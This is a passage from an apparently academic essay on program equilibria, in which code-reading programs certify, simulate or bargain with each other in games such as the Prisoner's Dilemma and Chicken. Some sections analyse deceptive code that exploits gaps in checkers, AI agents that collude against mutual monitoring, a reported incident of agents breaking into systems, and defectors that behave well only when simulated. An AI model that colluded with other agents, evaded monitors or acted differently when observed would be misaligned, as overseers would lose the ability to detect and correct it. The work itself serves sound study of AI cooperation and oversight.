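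Frank's argument allows for some faking. If cheats could imitate the signs of honesty perfectly and without effort, nobody could tell them from honest people, so cheats would earn more and honest people would disappear. If nobody could imitate the signs and checking took no effort, honest people would deal only with each other. Cheats would then disappear because, as Frank points out in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, defectors who can cheat only other defectors earn very little. Real societies contain both types, which Frank explains by the effort it takes to tell them apart.

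Suppose, with the payoffs used here, that honest people can give up 0.5 points per deal to examine potential partners closely enough to avoid every cheat.

- If they do, they deal only with each other and get 1.5. Cheats have to deal with other cheats and get 0, so their share shrinks.
- If they trust blindly, they get 2 from an honest partner and −1 from a cheat. This is better than paying for scrutiny when more than 5/6 of the population are honest. But cheats then get 3 from every honest partner, so they earn more than honest people and their share grows.

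The population settles at about 83% honest people and 17% cheats. Free riding on other people's checks ruined the population of Plain, Hostile and Strict when checking reduced payoffs. It does less damage here because honest people can choose their partners and can start checking again as soon as cheats become common.

Frank's model suggests that deceptive programs would never quite disappear, since authors would relax their checks whenever such programs became rare. But while each human cheat has to learn to fake the signs of honesty, and some never manage, code is easy to copy. Once one author finds a gap in a checker, others can use it too, and e can jump from almost 0 to almost 1 against every opponent that uses the same checker.

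Deceptive code does less damage when opponents use different checkers. If a population used four equally common checkers with unrelated gaps, an author who found a gap in one would deceive a quarter of the opponents. This is below the limit of 0.53, so the author would still do better with analyzable, cooperative code. An author who found gaps in three of the four would do better by defecting.

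## Games in which being readable is a disadvantage

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a strict checker loses nothing by defecting when its analysis returns "unknown", because defection earns one point more than cooperation whatever the opponent does. In other games, refusing to cooperate can also hurt the checker, and a program that opponents can read may do worse than one they cannot.

### Refusing on "unknown" in Chicken

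In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Other player swerves | Other player dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2 | 1 |
| **Dare** | 3 | 0 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. In two of the Nash equilibria, one player dares and gets 3 while the other swerves and gets 1. In a third, each player dares with probability 1/2 and gets 1.5 on average.

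If swerving counts as C and daring as D, Strict can play Chicken with its code unchanged. It dares unless it finds a proof that the opponent swerves. The proof that two strict checkers with large budgets cooperate does not depend on payoffs, so here both swerve and get 2. They still form a program equilibrium, because an author who switches to a program that dares gets 0.

What changes is the price of the default. Strict still never swerves against a program that dares, but in Chicken this guarantee gives it 0 instead of 1. Suppose an unreadable opponent dares with probability p, whatever the checker does:

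```
swerving pays   2·(1 − p) + 1·p  =  2 − p
daring pays     3·(1 − p) + 0·p  =  3 − 3p
```

Daring earns more than swerving only if p is below 1/2. In the earlier population of 80 cooperative and 20 hostile programs, with an innocent failure rate of 10%, an "unknown" program is hostile with probability 0.71, so swerving earns 1.29 and daring 0.86. With a failure rate of 50%, that probability is 0.33, so daring earns 2 and swerving 1.67. A checker should therefore dare when an "unknown" verdict is weak evidence of hostility and swerve when it is strong evidence.

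This helps authors who intend to dare. If opponents know that a program dares, their best reply is to swerve, which gives its author 3, one point more than cooperative, analyzable code earns. Strict opponents could still deter these authors. The critical share of strict opponents depends only on T, R and P, which are 3, 2 and 0 in Chicken too, so it would again be a third if analyzable code takes no extra effort to write and never fails.

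But authors now have less reason to submit strict checkers. In a population of Strict, Plain and Hostile programs, Strict and Plain both get 2 against each other and against their own copies. Against Hostile, Plain gets 1 and Strict gets 0, so Plain outperforms Strict whenever any hostile programs are present. If a few hostile programs keep arriving, the share of Strict eventually falls below a third, and Hostile starts to spread. The population ends up half Plain and half Hostile, with an average payoff of 1.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with free checking, the same arrivals would have given Strict an advantage over Plain.

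Whether the threat to dare on "unknown" works therefore depends on who commits first. If an author publishes a strict checker and cannot change it, the other author's best reply is a program that provably swerves, and both get 2. If an author first publishes a program that always dares, the best reply is to swerve and get 1. If an author announces a strict policy but can still rewrite the program after learning that the opponent will dare, the author has a reason to rewrite it, so the threat is not very credible.

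An author might try to avoid crashes with a flexible program, one that swerves if it proves that its opponent dares and otherwise dares. It gets 1 against Hostile instead of 0. But anyone who reads it in advance knows that Hostile will get 3 against it, so being readable gives opponents a reason to dare. Two copies of the flexible program also crash into each other. If one copy found a proof that the other dares, the other would find the same proof and swerve, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Neither copy therefore finds a proof, and both dare.

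Kovařík and colleagues reach a similar result for a player who can simulate the other. If somebody pays the simulator to look, it always looks, and the simulated player can dare, knowing that the simulator will see this and swerve. With the payoffs above, the simulator gets 1, which is no more than it would get in any equilibrium without simulation. In Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to meet but prefer different places, simulation can help the simulator because it removes the equilibrium in which both choose at random and often miss each other. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always chooses its best reply and never carries out a threat that would lower its own payoff, and they note that this limits how widely their results apply. A strict checker in Chicken can deter the other player only because it does carry out such threats.

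### Bargaining with a program that can read

Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a checker can demand more than cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program games, which is the benchmark in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. It says that a program equilibrium can produce any pair of average payoffs that the players can reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 0, since a player can always defect. Like ExactCopy, each program in the proof plays its part of the agreed outcome if the other program's text is the expected one, and otherwise punishes.

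If player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y, their average payoffs are 3y − x and 3x − y. The table lists some outcomes that the theorem allows.

| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4 of the time | always | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 of the time | always | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 of the time | always | 2.67 | 0 |

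A greedy checker can be written to reach one of the lower rows. Suppose it cooperates half the time if it proves that the opponent always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. An author who submits Plain gets 0.5 points against this checker, and an author whose program defects gets 0. Strict cannot prove that the greedy checker cooperates, so both programs defect and both authors get 0. Submitting Strict therefore avoids the unequal split, but its author gives up the 0.5 points that Plain would have earned.

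Readable code can also put a bargaining program at a disadvantage by revealing the lowest offer it will accept. Suppose one program proposes how to split 10 points and another accepts or rejects the proposal, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. If the responder accepts any offer of at least 2 points, a proposer that reads its code offers exactly 2 and keeps 8. A proposer that cannot read the code might treat the responder's minimum as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5. An offer of x points, up to 5, then succeeds with probability x/5 and leaves the proposer 10 − x. The average gain is x(10 − x)/5, which is greatest at x = 5, so the unreadable responder gets 5 points instead of 2.

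The responder's author could instead write a program with a higher limit. A proposer that reads the program and chooses its best reply will offer 5 if the program rejects anything below 5, and 9 if it rejects anything below 9. Readable code therefore hurts an author whose program reveals their true limit but helps one who commits to a higher limit. Proposers can also commit, for example by never offering more than 3, and if both sides commit to tough limits, neither gets anything. This is Chicken again, with a range of demands instead of two actions.

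Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) warn in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that several outcomes may be efficient and arguably fair, so programs must either aim for the same one or be flexible about which they accept. Neither proving that an opponent is willing to cooperate nor choosing a different method of analysis settles which split to cooperate on. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs that run each other can reach any split that leaves every player strictly above their minimum if they share a source of random numbers. Without a shared source, they can reach only some of the outcomes in the folk theorem.

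### Who gains when one player reads the other

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate on. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a game in which one player picks a number and the other tries to guess it. The guesser takes 1 point from the picker if the guess is right and loses 1 point to the picker if it is wrong. With ten numbers and no way to simulate the picker, the picker chooses at random and the guesser loses 0.8 points on average. If the guesser can simulate the picker and learn the number by giving up less than 1.8 points, the guesser always does so, and the picker loses every game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game, the option to simulate never lowers the simulator's payoff in equilibrium and never raises the other player's.

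However, the picker loses because the opponent predicts the number, and code can be readable without making that prediction possible. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. Suppose a robot chooses each move with probability 1/3, using random numbers nobody can predict. An opponent who reads all of its code learns only that each move is equally likely, which is no help. If the opponent can also predict the random numbers, the opponent wins every time. The opponent also wins every time if the author picks at random among three robots that each play a fixed move, because the submitted robot's code reveals its move. An author in a zero-sum game should therefore write a program that randomizes its own moves.

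In games that are not zero-sum, reading can even hurt the reader. The next table shows an example from Kovařík and colleagues, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does. The row player expects this and plays Down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the row player can instead read the column player's program and choose the best reply to it, the column player can submit a program that plays Right. The row player then answers with Up, and gets 1 while the column player gets 2. This outcome is an additional equilibrium if reading is free, and it replaces the old one if somebody pays the row player to read. The row player would prefer to be unable to read, because the column player could then no longer use its program to influence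 the row player's move.

Being readable can also hurt both players. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a company together and earn 100 each. The partner who handles the profits puts them into an account with a four-letter password. The other partner could try to guess it, but a wrong guess leads to prison and a payoff of −999, so they don't try. If they can easily simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money and raise their payoff to 200. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the company. A random password that simulation cannot predict solves the problem. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* uses this kind of example to prove that in some games both players gain only if the simulating player learns less.

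The games in which both players gain from simulation are those where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, like the game between Alice and Bobble. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for simulation that is cheap enough and reveals the exact action. The 2024 paper shows that the benefit can disappear when simulation reveals only probabilities. In its version, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if she lends him money and his robot cooperates. If the robot defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains it. Bob has no reason to submit a robot that always cooperates, because Alice will still trust one that cooperates 99% of the time. He can lower the probability to 5/6, where trusting the robot earns Alice nothing on average. She then has no reason to pay for a simulation, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

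Alice does better if she can also trust the robot partially, which earns each of them $10,000 if it cooperates and moves $25,000 from her to Bob if it defects. Bob's robot now has to cooperate at least 75/85, or about 88%, of the time for Alice to trust it fully, rather than partially, after reading it. If a simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits a robot with this minimum cooperation rate 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She gains about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200. A readable program helps its author here partly because the reader can choose partial trust.

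No simple rule separates all games where reading helps from those where it hurts. The 2024 paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether this kind of simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, so nobody knows an efficient method for deciding this, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

### Revealing information only to those who reveal theirs

Authors who fear having their programs read could make them readable only under certain conditions. Di Giovanni and Clifton study this in games where players have private information. Their motivating example is two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share. If country 2 refuses, they fight, the winner takes everything, and both suffer losses from the fighting. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

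Suppose that a strong country 2 would win a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, and that war costs each side a tenth of the territory's value. A strong country 2 then accepts any share of the territory of at least 0.6, and a weak one accepts any share of at least 0.2. If country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.2, which earns it 0.65 on average, compared with 0.4 from an offer that both types accept. The countries therefore fight whenever country 2 is strong.

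Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two locations is its weak point, and country 1 could then launch a surprise attack there. Without inspections, country 1 does not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong location than it would gain by attacking the right one. If a strong country 2 allowed an inspection, it would expose its weak point and get an offer of only 0.6, which is no more than it expects from fighting. It therefore refuses inspection, and war follows even though it could have proved its strength.

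Di Giovanni and Clifton let each player submit a device that reads the other devices and decides both how to act and whom to give its private information. Their equilibrium works as follows:

- If all players have submitted the agreed devices, the devices disclose everything to each other and carry out the agreed actions.
- If one player has submitted something else, the remaining devices disclose their information only to each other and use it to punish that player.

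The player who deviates must learn nothing, because the punishment may work only while that player is uncertain. In the example, both devices could agree to give a strong country 2 a share of 0.65 and to rule out a surprise attack. Country 2 would then get more than the 0.6 it expects from war, and country 1 would get 0.35 instead of 0.2.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. Any outcome the players could bring about together can occur in equilibrium if each player, whatever their private information, expects at least as much as they could secure when the others coordinate to punish them. In Forges's 2013 theorem, players could not prove their private information, so an outcome also had to leave nobody with a reason to lie about it. Conditional disclosure removes this restriction.

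The result assumes that players can withhold information but not falsify it, that each device can respond to the others' devices, and that all of them have access to a common random signal. Di Giovanni and Clifton call this an idealized standard, because neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough to meet it. They also worry that separately trained neural networks will not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

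Their devices recognize each other by identity, which makes them as fragile as ExactCopy. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that run each other to see whether the others disclose and cooperate. To keep the simulations from going on forever, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. An opponent can exploit this, but with ε = 1%, a player who switches to another program gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

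### Proving one property and hiding the rest

Conditional disclosure fails if the source code itself contains the private information, because an opponent who reads the code learns that information before any program decides whether to disclose it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest dividing a program into modules so that its author can publish the module that makes decisions without the one that stores private data. Alternatively, both sides could put copies of their AI agents into a secure box. The copies inspect each other's full code but cannot act outside the box, and they report only what the programs have decided to do and to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside.

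A strict checker needs even less than a module, only the fact that its opponent cooperates with it. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to convince somebody that a statement has a proof without showing the proof. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, these zero-knowledge proofs work for any statement whose ordinary proof is short enough to check. An author could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and then prove that the program with this fingerprint cooperates with the checker. The checker would have to accept this evidence instead of searching the program's text, with a tiny chance of accepting a false claim. Somebody would still have to make sure that the program that runs matches the fingerprint.

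This reply works well when the private information is unrelated to what the opponent needs to know. The partner in the joint company could prove that the profits are in the account without revealing the password, and country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, if it can separate the two facts. In bargaining, the private information is what the opponent wants to know. The program that accepts 2 of the 10 points can prove that it accepts 5 without revealing its limit. But a skeptical proposer may ask it to prove that it rejects 4, and treat failure as evidence that it would accept 4.

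### Cooperation at other people's expense

The calculations so far count only the two players' payoffs. Suppose that mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes 10 points from a third party. Compared with mutual defection, the players together gain 4 points, so the three parties together lose 6. The critical share of strict checkers is still the same, because the formula leaves out the third party's loss. Refusing to cooperate when the analysis returns "unknown" therefore rewards analyzable code as much for collusion as for harmless cooperation.

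Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with this case. They define collusion as coordination that benefits AI agents by their own preferences but defeats the purpose of the rules they operate under. Some proposed safety methods rely on agents that challenge or monitor each other. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both prefer that neither reports, staying silent is cooperation and reporting is defection. Two agents that work like Strict would both stay silent, and each would have a reason to be readable to the other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, although this seemed to be against their individual interests.

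Transparency is a risk when cooperation means collusion, so a designer who wanted agents to report each other would try to keep it below the threshold at which the simulated populations began to cooperate fully. The simulations give two reasons not to rely on this. In the version where programs look similar if they act similarly, populations cycle and cooperate some of the time in three narrow ranges of low transparency. Under the opposite assumption about proofs of failed searches, no single threshold separates collusion from defection. Duclaux and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that transparency has a similar effect on large language models.

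Undetectable deviations undermine honest cooperation, but here they protect outsiders. If an agent can report to its overseers without the other agent being able to tell, mutual silence is no longer an equilibrium in which each player chooses a single program. The other agent must also be unable to read the part of the code that decides whether to report. Overseers would therefore want to read both agents' code while keeping the agents from reading each other's, which is impossible if the code is published to everyone.

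## How much analyzability to demand

Code is analyzable only relative to a checker, so whoever writes a strict checker decides how much analyzability opponents have to provide. They choose the sentence the checker tries to prove, the proof budget, the proof system and how certain the checker must be before it cooperates. If they demand too little, the checker cooperates with defectors, and if they demand too much, it refuses even programs that cooperate with it.

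### Which sentence to prove

Strict looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. The conditional checker of Critch and colleagues, mentioned earlier, settles for a weaker sentence. They call it CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"):

```
def Conditional(opp):        # with proof budget k
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
       "if Conditional cooperates when it reads opp,
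        then opp cooperates when it reads Conditional":
        return C
    return D
```

No opponent can exploit Conditional. It cooperates only if it has found a proof that the opponent will cooperate if it does, so whenever it cooperates, the opponent cooperates too.

A proof that the opponent cooperates can be turned into a proof of the weaker sentence by adding a few lines, but the reverse doesn't hold. The difference matters most when a program meets its own copy. For two copies of Conditional, the sentence has the form "if X, then X", so the budget only needs room to write it down. The proof stays fairly easy if one copy has its spaces in different places, as Oesterheld explains to Filan in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. For two copies of Strict, the proof needs Löb's theorem and a budget above a threshold that nobody has calculated.

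The weaker sentence is also true whenever Conditional defects, because its "if" part is then false. Conditional defects against Hostile, so the sentence it tries to prove there is true. It can't find a proof, because finding one would make it cooperate, and the sentence would then be false. Its defection therefore results from an "unknown" verdict on a true sentence, while the sentence Strict tries to prove is false.

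Demanding less analyzability has admitted few additional programs so far. Against the eight programs in the population study, Conditional plays the same actions as Strict if proofs of failed searches don't fit into the budget, as Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main analysis. Lenient might be an exception. Strict never cooperates with a lenient checker that has the same budget, but Duclaux and colleagues narrow the result for Conditional down to three cases. If Conditional finds its proof, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but Lenient proves that Conditional defects, both defect. If both searches fail, Lenient cooperates and Conditional exploits it.

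A checker can also test for a property that is easier to verify than the one its author cares about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* contains an example in which programs share a sequence of random numbers and also have private ones. In the example's equilibria, a program's action should not depend on its private numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this, so each program instead checks whether the other *reads* its private numbers. A program that reads them and ignores them has the desired property but still fails the test. Its author can easily fix this by deleting the line that reads them.

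### Why no budget admits every honest program

A larger budget never endangers Strict, whose guarantee holds for every k. But no budget is large enough for all honest programs. Exchanging C and D in the program that Duclaux and colleagues built to escape certification, and letting it face any opponent, gives this one:

```
def Elusive(opp):            # with a number k written into it
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
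       "Elusive cooperates when it reads opp":
        return D
    return C
```

As with the original, the search always fails, so Elusive cooperates with everybody. When Strict with the same k plays Elusive, it searches for the same proof, also fails to find it, and defects. Elusive's author therefore gets −1 even though Elusive always cooperates.

A strict checker with a much larger budget could certify this version of Elusive, since a long enough proof can go through all candidates of up to k characters and show that none works. But somebody can then write the larger number into Elusive, and going from a billion to a trillion characters makes Elusive only three digits longer.

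### An honest program that depends on a failed search

Nobody would write Elusive except to make a point. The same difficulty affects the more natural program mentioned earlier that cooperates with everybody except Lenient. Duclaux and colleagues call it CupodTrollBot, after CUPOD, the lenient checker:

```
def Grudge(opp):             # with proof budget k
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
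       "opp is the program Lenient":
        return D
    return C
```

Suppose Grudge meets Strict with the same budget.

1. Grudge's search fails, because Strict is not Lenient, so Grudge cooperates.
2. To certify this, Strict needs a proof of at most k characters that no proof of at most k characters shows "Strict is Lenient".
3. The texts of Strict and Lenient differ, and this has a short proof. But a short proof that a sentence is false doesn't settle whether the system also proves the sentence. In an inconsistent system, which proves some contradiction, both would have proofs.
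4. A proof of a contradiction can be extended by a few lines to prove anything, including "Strict is Lenient". A proof that Grudge's search fails therefore also shows that the system has no contradiction of up to roughly k characters.

So Strict has to prove, within k characters, that its own proof system is free of contradictions up to about the same length. Such a proof exists for any fixed length n, because only finitely many candidates need checking, but how long it has to be is an open question. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0. If ε were 1/2, this would be only 1,000 symbols for n = 1,000,000, so the lower bound doesn't rule out that the proof fits, though nobody has shown that it does.

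If the proof fits, both programs cooperate and get 2. If it doesn't, Strict defects and gets 3, while Grudge cooperates and gets −1. Duclaux and colleagues prove that one of these outcomes holds at large budgets, and that showing that both cooperate would settle the open question about consistency proofs.

Grudge's author could make the program easier to analyze without new results in logic, by having it compare the two texts directly, as ExactCopy does, instead of searching for a proof that they are the same. The comparison stops at the first character that differs, and a proof can follow it step by step. The new version treats every opponent as the old one did, but Strict can certify it with a modest budget.

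### Which proof system to use

Strict's author could also try to solve the problem by adding an axiom. Barasz and colleagues did this for PrudentBot, whose budget is unlimited. PrudentBot uses a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, to search for a proof that its opponent defects against Hostile. In the bounded setting of Duclaux and colleagues, all programs share one system and the only solution is a larger budget, which helps against Grudge only if Grudge's budget stays the same.

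A stronger proof system certifies more programs, but the checker's guarantee then depends on more axioms. If one of them is false, the system can certify defectors.

How much a budget allows also depends on the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues count every symbol at every step of a proof, including symbols carried over unchanged from the step before. A sentence of 500 symbols that stays for 200 steps adds more than 100,000 symbols to the length. Critch and colleagues assume a language that lets proofs introduce abbreviations, so the same argument might be much shorter there. An honest program can pass one checker with k = 1,000,000 and fail another with the same k.

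The opponent's programming language matters less, because Peano Arithmetic can describe programs in any language. But Critch and colleagues expect experiments to be more efficient if authors use languages designed for verification.

### How certain the checker has to be

Certainty can refer to how often a program cooperates. The randomized checker of Critch and colleagues cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Requiring q = 1 would exclude every program that defects by chance, even rarely. But with any lower value, authors gain by having their programs cooperate only as often as the checker requires. With q = 0.95, a program that always cooperates against the checker averages 3 · 0.95 − 1 = 1.85 points, while one that cooperates exactly 95% of the time averages 1.90. If all programs cooperate with probability q, each author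 gets 2q, which is 1 point at q = 0.5. Oesterheld tells Filan that game theory gives no clear answer on how harshly to punish an opponent for defecting 5% more often.

Certainty can also be about which program the opponent is. In the partial-transparency experiment of Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperate if the probability that the opponent is acceptable is at least the caution level α. If the probabilities are accurate, cooperating when this probability is exactly α earns Strict at least 2α − (1 − α) = 3α − 1 points on average, which is 0.5 for α = 0.5 and 1.4 for α = 0.8.

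Duclaux and colleagues generate the probabilities from a distance between programs. In the behavioral version, the distance is the number of the eight opponents against which two programs act differently. In the source-code version, it is the number of edits that turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, divided by the size of the larger tree. A program at distance d from the true opponent gets a weight of e^(−d/T), and the weights are scaled to sum to 1. A higher temperature T makes the observation less precise. At T = 0 it identifies the opponent, and at very high T all eight programs look equally likely.

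To compare the two versions, Duclaux and colleagues convert temperature into transparency. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, and transparency is the share of these bits that an observation supplies on average. A transparency of 0.14 therefore corresponds to 0.42 bits.

At T = 1 in the behavioral version, transparency comes to about 0.54. If the opponent submitted Strict, the observation assigns:

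- 67% to Strict;
- 9% each to TitForTatBot, OBot and Lenient;
- 3% to Hostile;
- about 2% to the other three programs together.

Strict would cooperate with Strict, TitForTatBot and Plain, which add up to 77%. Two copies of Strict therefore cooperate at a caution of 0.7 but defect at 0.8, although each could prove that the other cooperates if it knew which program it was facing. Two copies of TitForTatBot cooperate at 0.8 because they accept more kinds of opponent, which add up to 86%.

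The next table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, in steps of 0.01.

| Caution | Behavioral | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the checker's caution is 0.7 or lower, cooperation requires less transparency if observations depend on source code than if they depend on behavior. At a caution of 0.8 or 0.9, it requires more.

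Cooperation appears abruptly at each threshold because of the rule for combining the probabilities. A slightly clearer observation raises the sum only slightly, but once the sum passes α, the program switches from D to C. The most demanding checkers lose the most. At a caution of 1, even a transparency of 0.99 permits no fully cooperative equilibrium, so a checker that requires certainty gains nothing from almost complete information.

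These thresholds are evidence that a small drop in the certainty checkers demand can matter a great deal, but the numbers probably won't hold for other sets of programs.

### When two sides have different standards

Two honest programs can fail each other's checks. Suppose companies A and B each write a strict checker and a program it can certify, but each uses a proof system that the other's checker can't handle. The programs would cooperate if they could certify each other, but both checkers return "unknown" and both companies get 0.

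Programmers can agree on a standard if they talk beforehand, but Oesterheld points out to Filan that this is much harder if they write their programs independently and at different times. Critch and colleagues note a trade-off between allowing varied implementations and verifying them quickly, so programs would be slow to check under a common standard that allowed every style of code.

Even if both companies want a common standard, each prefers its own. Suppose adapting to the other's standard lowers a company's payoff by 0.5 points. If only B adapts, A gets 2 and B gets 1.5, and the reverse holds if only A adapts. If neither adapts, both get 0. If both adapt, their standards still differ and both get −0.5. This is a Battle of the Sexes game. If the companies can't communicate and play the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each adapts with probability 3/8. They end up with the same standard only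 47% of the time and earn 0.75 on average, half of what the adapting company would get under an agreement.

The company that publishes first and can't change its code sets the standard, because the other company does best by adapting to it. A standard also has an advantage if more checkers accept it. Suppose 70% of strict checkers accept only standard A and 30% accept only standard B. A program certified under A earns 1.4 points on average, and adding a B certificate would bring another 0.6. Adding an A certificate to a program certified under B would bring another 1.4. If a second certificate lowers a program's score by 1 point per game, it's only worth getting for programs certified under B.

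Checkers could instead accept either kind of proof, or demand both. Suppose each checker fails 10% of honest, analyzable programs and these errors are independent. Accepting either proof lowers the innocent failure rate f to 1%, and demanding both raises it to 19%. But if either proof is enough, someone writing deceptive code needs a gap in only one checker. The table shows how the critical share of strict opponents changes with the fraction of deceptive programs each checker wrongly certifies, for a cost c of 0.2.

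| Wrongly certified by each checker | One checker | Either proof | Both proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| **1%** | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Accepting either proof makes sense only if both checkers are reliable. If they aren't, demanding both proofs protects the incentive better, even though more honest programs fail. Real checkers probably do badly on the same complicated programs, so the two rules would differ less. Demanding a second proof would also raise c.

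### Running the program instead of reading it

A checker that can't prove what its opponent does might still be able to run it. Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that avoids the endless chain of simulations by sometimes cooperating without looking. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes it as follows:

```
def Sampler(opp):            # with a small probability ε
    with probability ε:
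        return C
    otherwise:
        return the action that opp plays against Sampler
```

If two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε by playing C, which every earlier run then copies. So both programs cooperate with certainty, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations.

Let an opponent cooperate with probability p. Sampler then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's average payoff is

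```
3·[ε + (1 − ε)·p] − p   =   3ε + (2 − 3ε)·p
```

This rises with p as long as ε is below 2/3, so the best reply is always to cooperate, and two copies of Sampler form a program equilibrium. A defector still gets a small gain, which shrinks as simulations get longer:

| ε | Average number of simulations | Hostile's payoff against Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.003 |

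Oesterheld agrees with Filan that long chains are wasteful, and suggests that a program could recognize the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random, and work out the result without running each step.

Sampler also cooperates with proof-based checkers such as Conditional, which cooperates if it can prove that Sampler will cooperate whenever it does. The proof is easy because Sampler either cooperates anyway or copies Conditional's action, so both cooperate. Companies that rely on proofs can therefore work with companies that rely on simulation without a common standard.

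The method fails with three players because each Sampler would have to run two others. At ε = 1%, every simulation would start 1.98 new ones on average, so the tenth generation alone would contain more than 900. Running only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. In an example from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, all three players get 6 if they cooperate, but player 2 can get 11 by defecting. To deter this, player 3 has to defect in response while player 1 takes 3 points from player 2, leaving player 2 with 5. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

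The solution in the same paper uses random numbers that all programs share. Each program uses these numbers to determine how many rounds of an imagined repeated game came before, then simulates all players in each of those rounds. Simulated programs receive the same numbers with the first few removed, so they behave as if they were in an earlier round and can't detect that a later one exists. The simulations stop at the first round, and player 1 can see who defected first.

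Simulation rewards cooperation but not readability. It is easy to implement and works on programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks. For example, Strict returns "unknown" for Scrambled, but Sampler can find out what Scrambled does in a few minutes. If all opponents are Samplers, an author gets 2 for an unreadable cooperative program and 2 − c for an analyzable one. The author still has to write a program that finishes in reasonable time and behaves the same in simulation as in the real game.

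The reward for analyzable code then has to come from strict opponents. Suppose a share q of the opponents are strict, the rest are Samplers, and the author's program defects against anyone who defects against it. Making this program analyzable adds 2(1 − f) points for each strict opponent. With f = 0.1 and c = 0.2, this is worthwhile if q is above 11%. If c is 1, as it might be for an author who has to replace a neural network with simpler code, q has to be above 56%.

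Filan suggests trying a proof first and simulating the opponent if no proof turns up. In the earlier population of 80 cooperative and 20 obfuscated defecting programs, with f = 0.1, this checker would gain 16 points over Strict in 100 games from the 8 cooperative programs that Strict refuses. It would lose a point to each defector that recognizes the simulation and behaves well in it, so it beats Strict if fewer than 16 of the 20 defectors do this. With f = 0.5, the gain is 80 points, and the checker beats Strict even if all 20 defectors fool it.

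Each author therefore has a reason to simulate programs that the checker cannot certify, especially if many honest programs are hard to analyze. But if all authors do this, unreadable code has no penalty, and defectors that can recognize a simulation get 3 points from every opponent. Refusing to cooperate when the checker returns "unknown" maintains everyone's incentive to write analyzable code, but the author who refuses loses partners.

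## Software checkers that already refuse unproven code

Some computer systems already refuse any code that a checker cannot certify. They reject code when the checker can't tell whether it is safe, just as they reject code proven dangerous, so the author must change the code or do without the system. Most ordinary computers run unfamiliar programs unless a scanner recognizes them as harmful, which is why malware authors scramble their code. Four systems that refuse unproven or unreadable code provide evidence on whether refusal makes authors write analyzable code, and what the drawbacks are.

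### Proof-carrying code

In the program games, each strict checker has to find its own proof, and the search is hopeless at realistic lengths. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) has the code's author find the proof instead. Its setting is a kernel, the core of an operating system, that lets users install small programs inside it for speed. A faulty program there can corrupt the whole machine.

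The kernel first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, which implies that the program is safe. It also contains the rules that proofs may use and a description of the conditions under which the kernel will start the program. The exchange then takes four steps:

1. The author runs the procedure on the program and gets the statement to prove.
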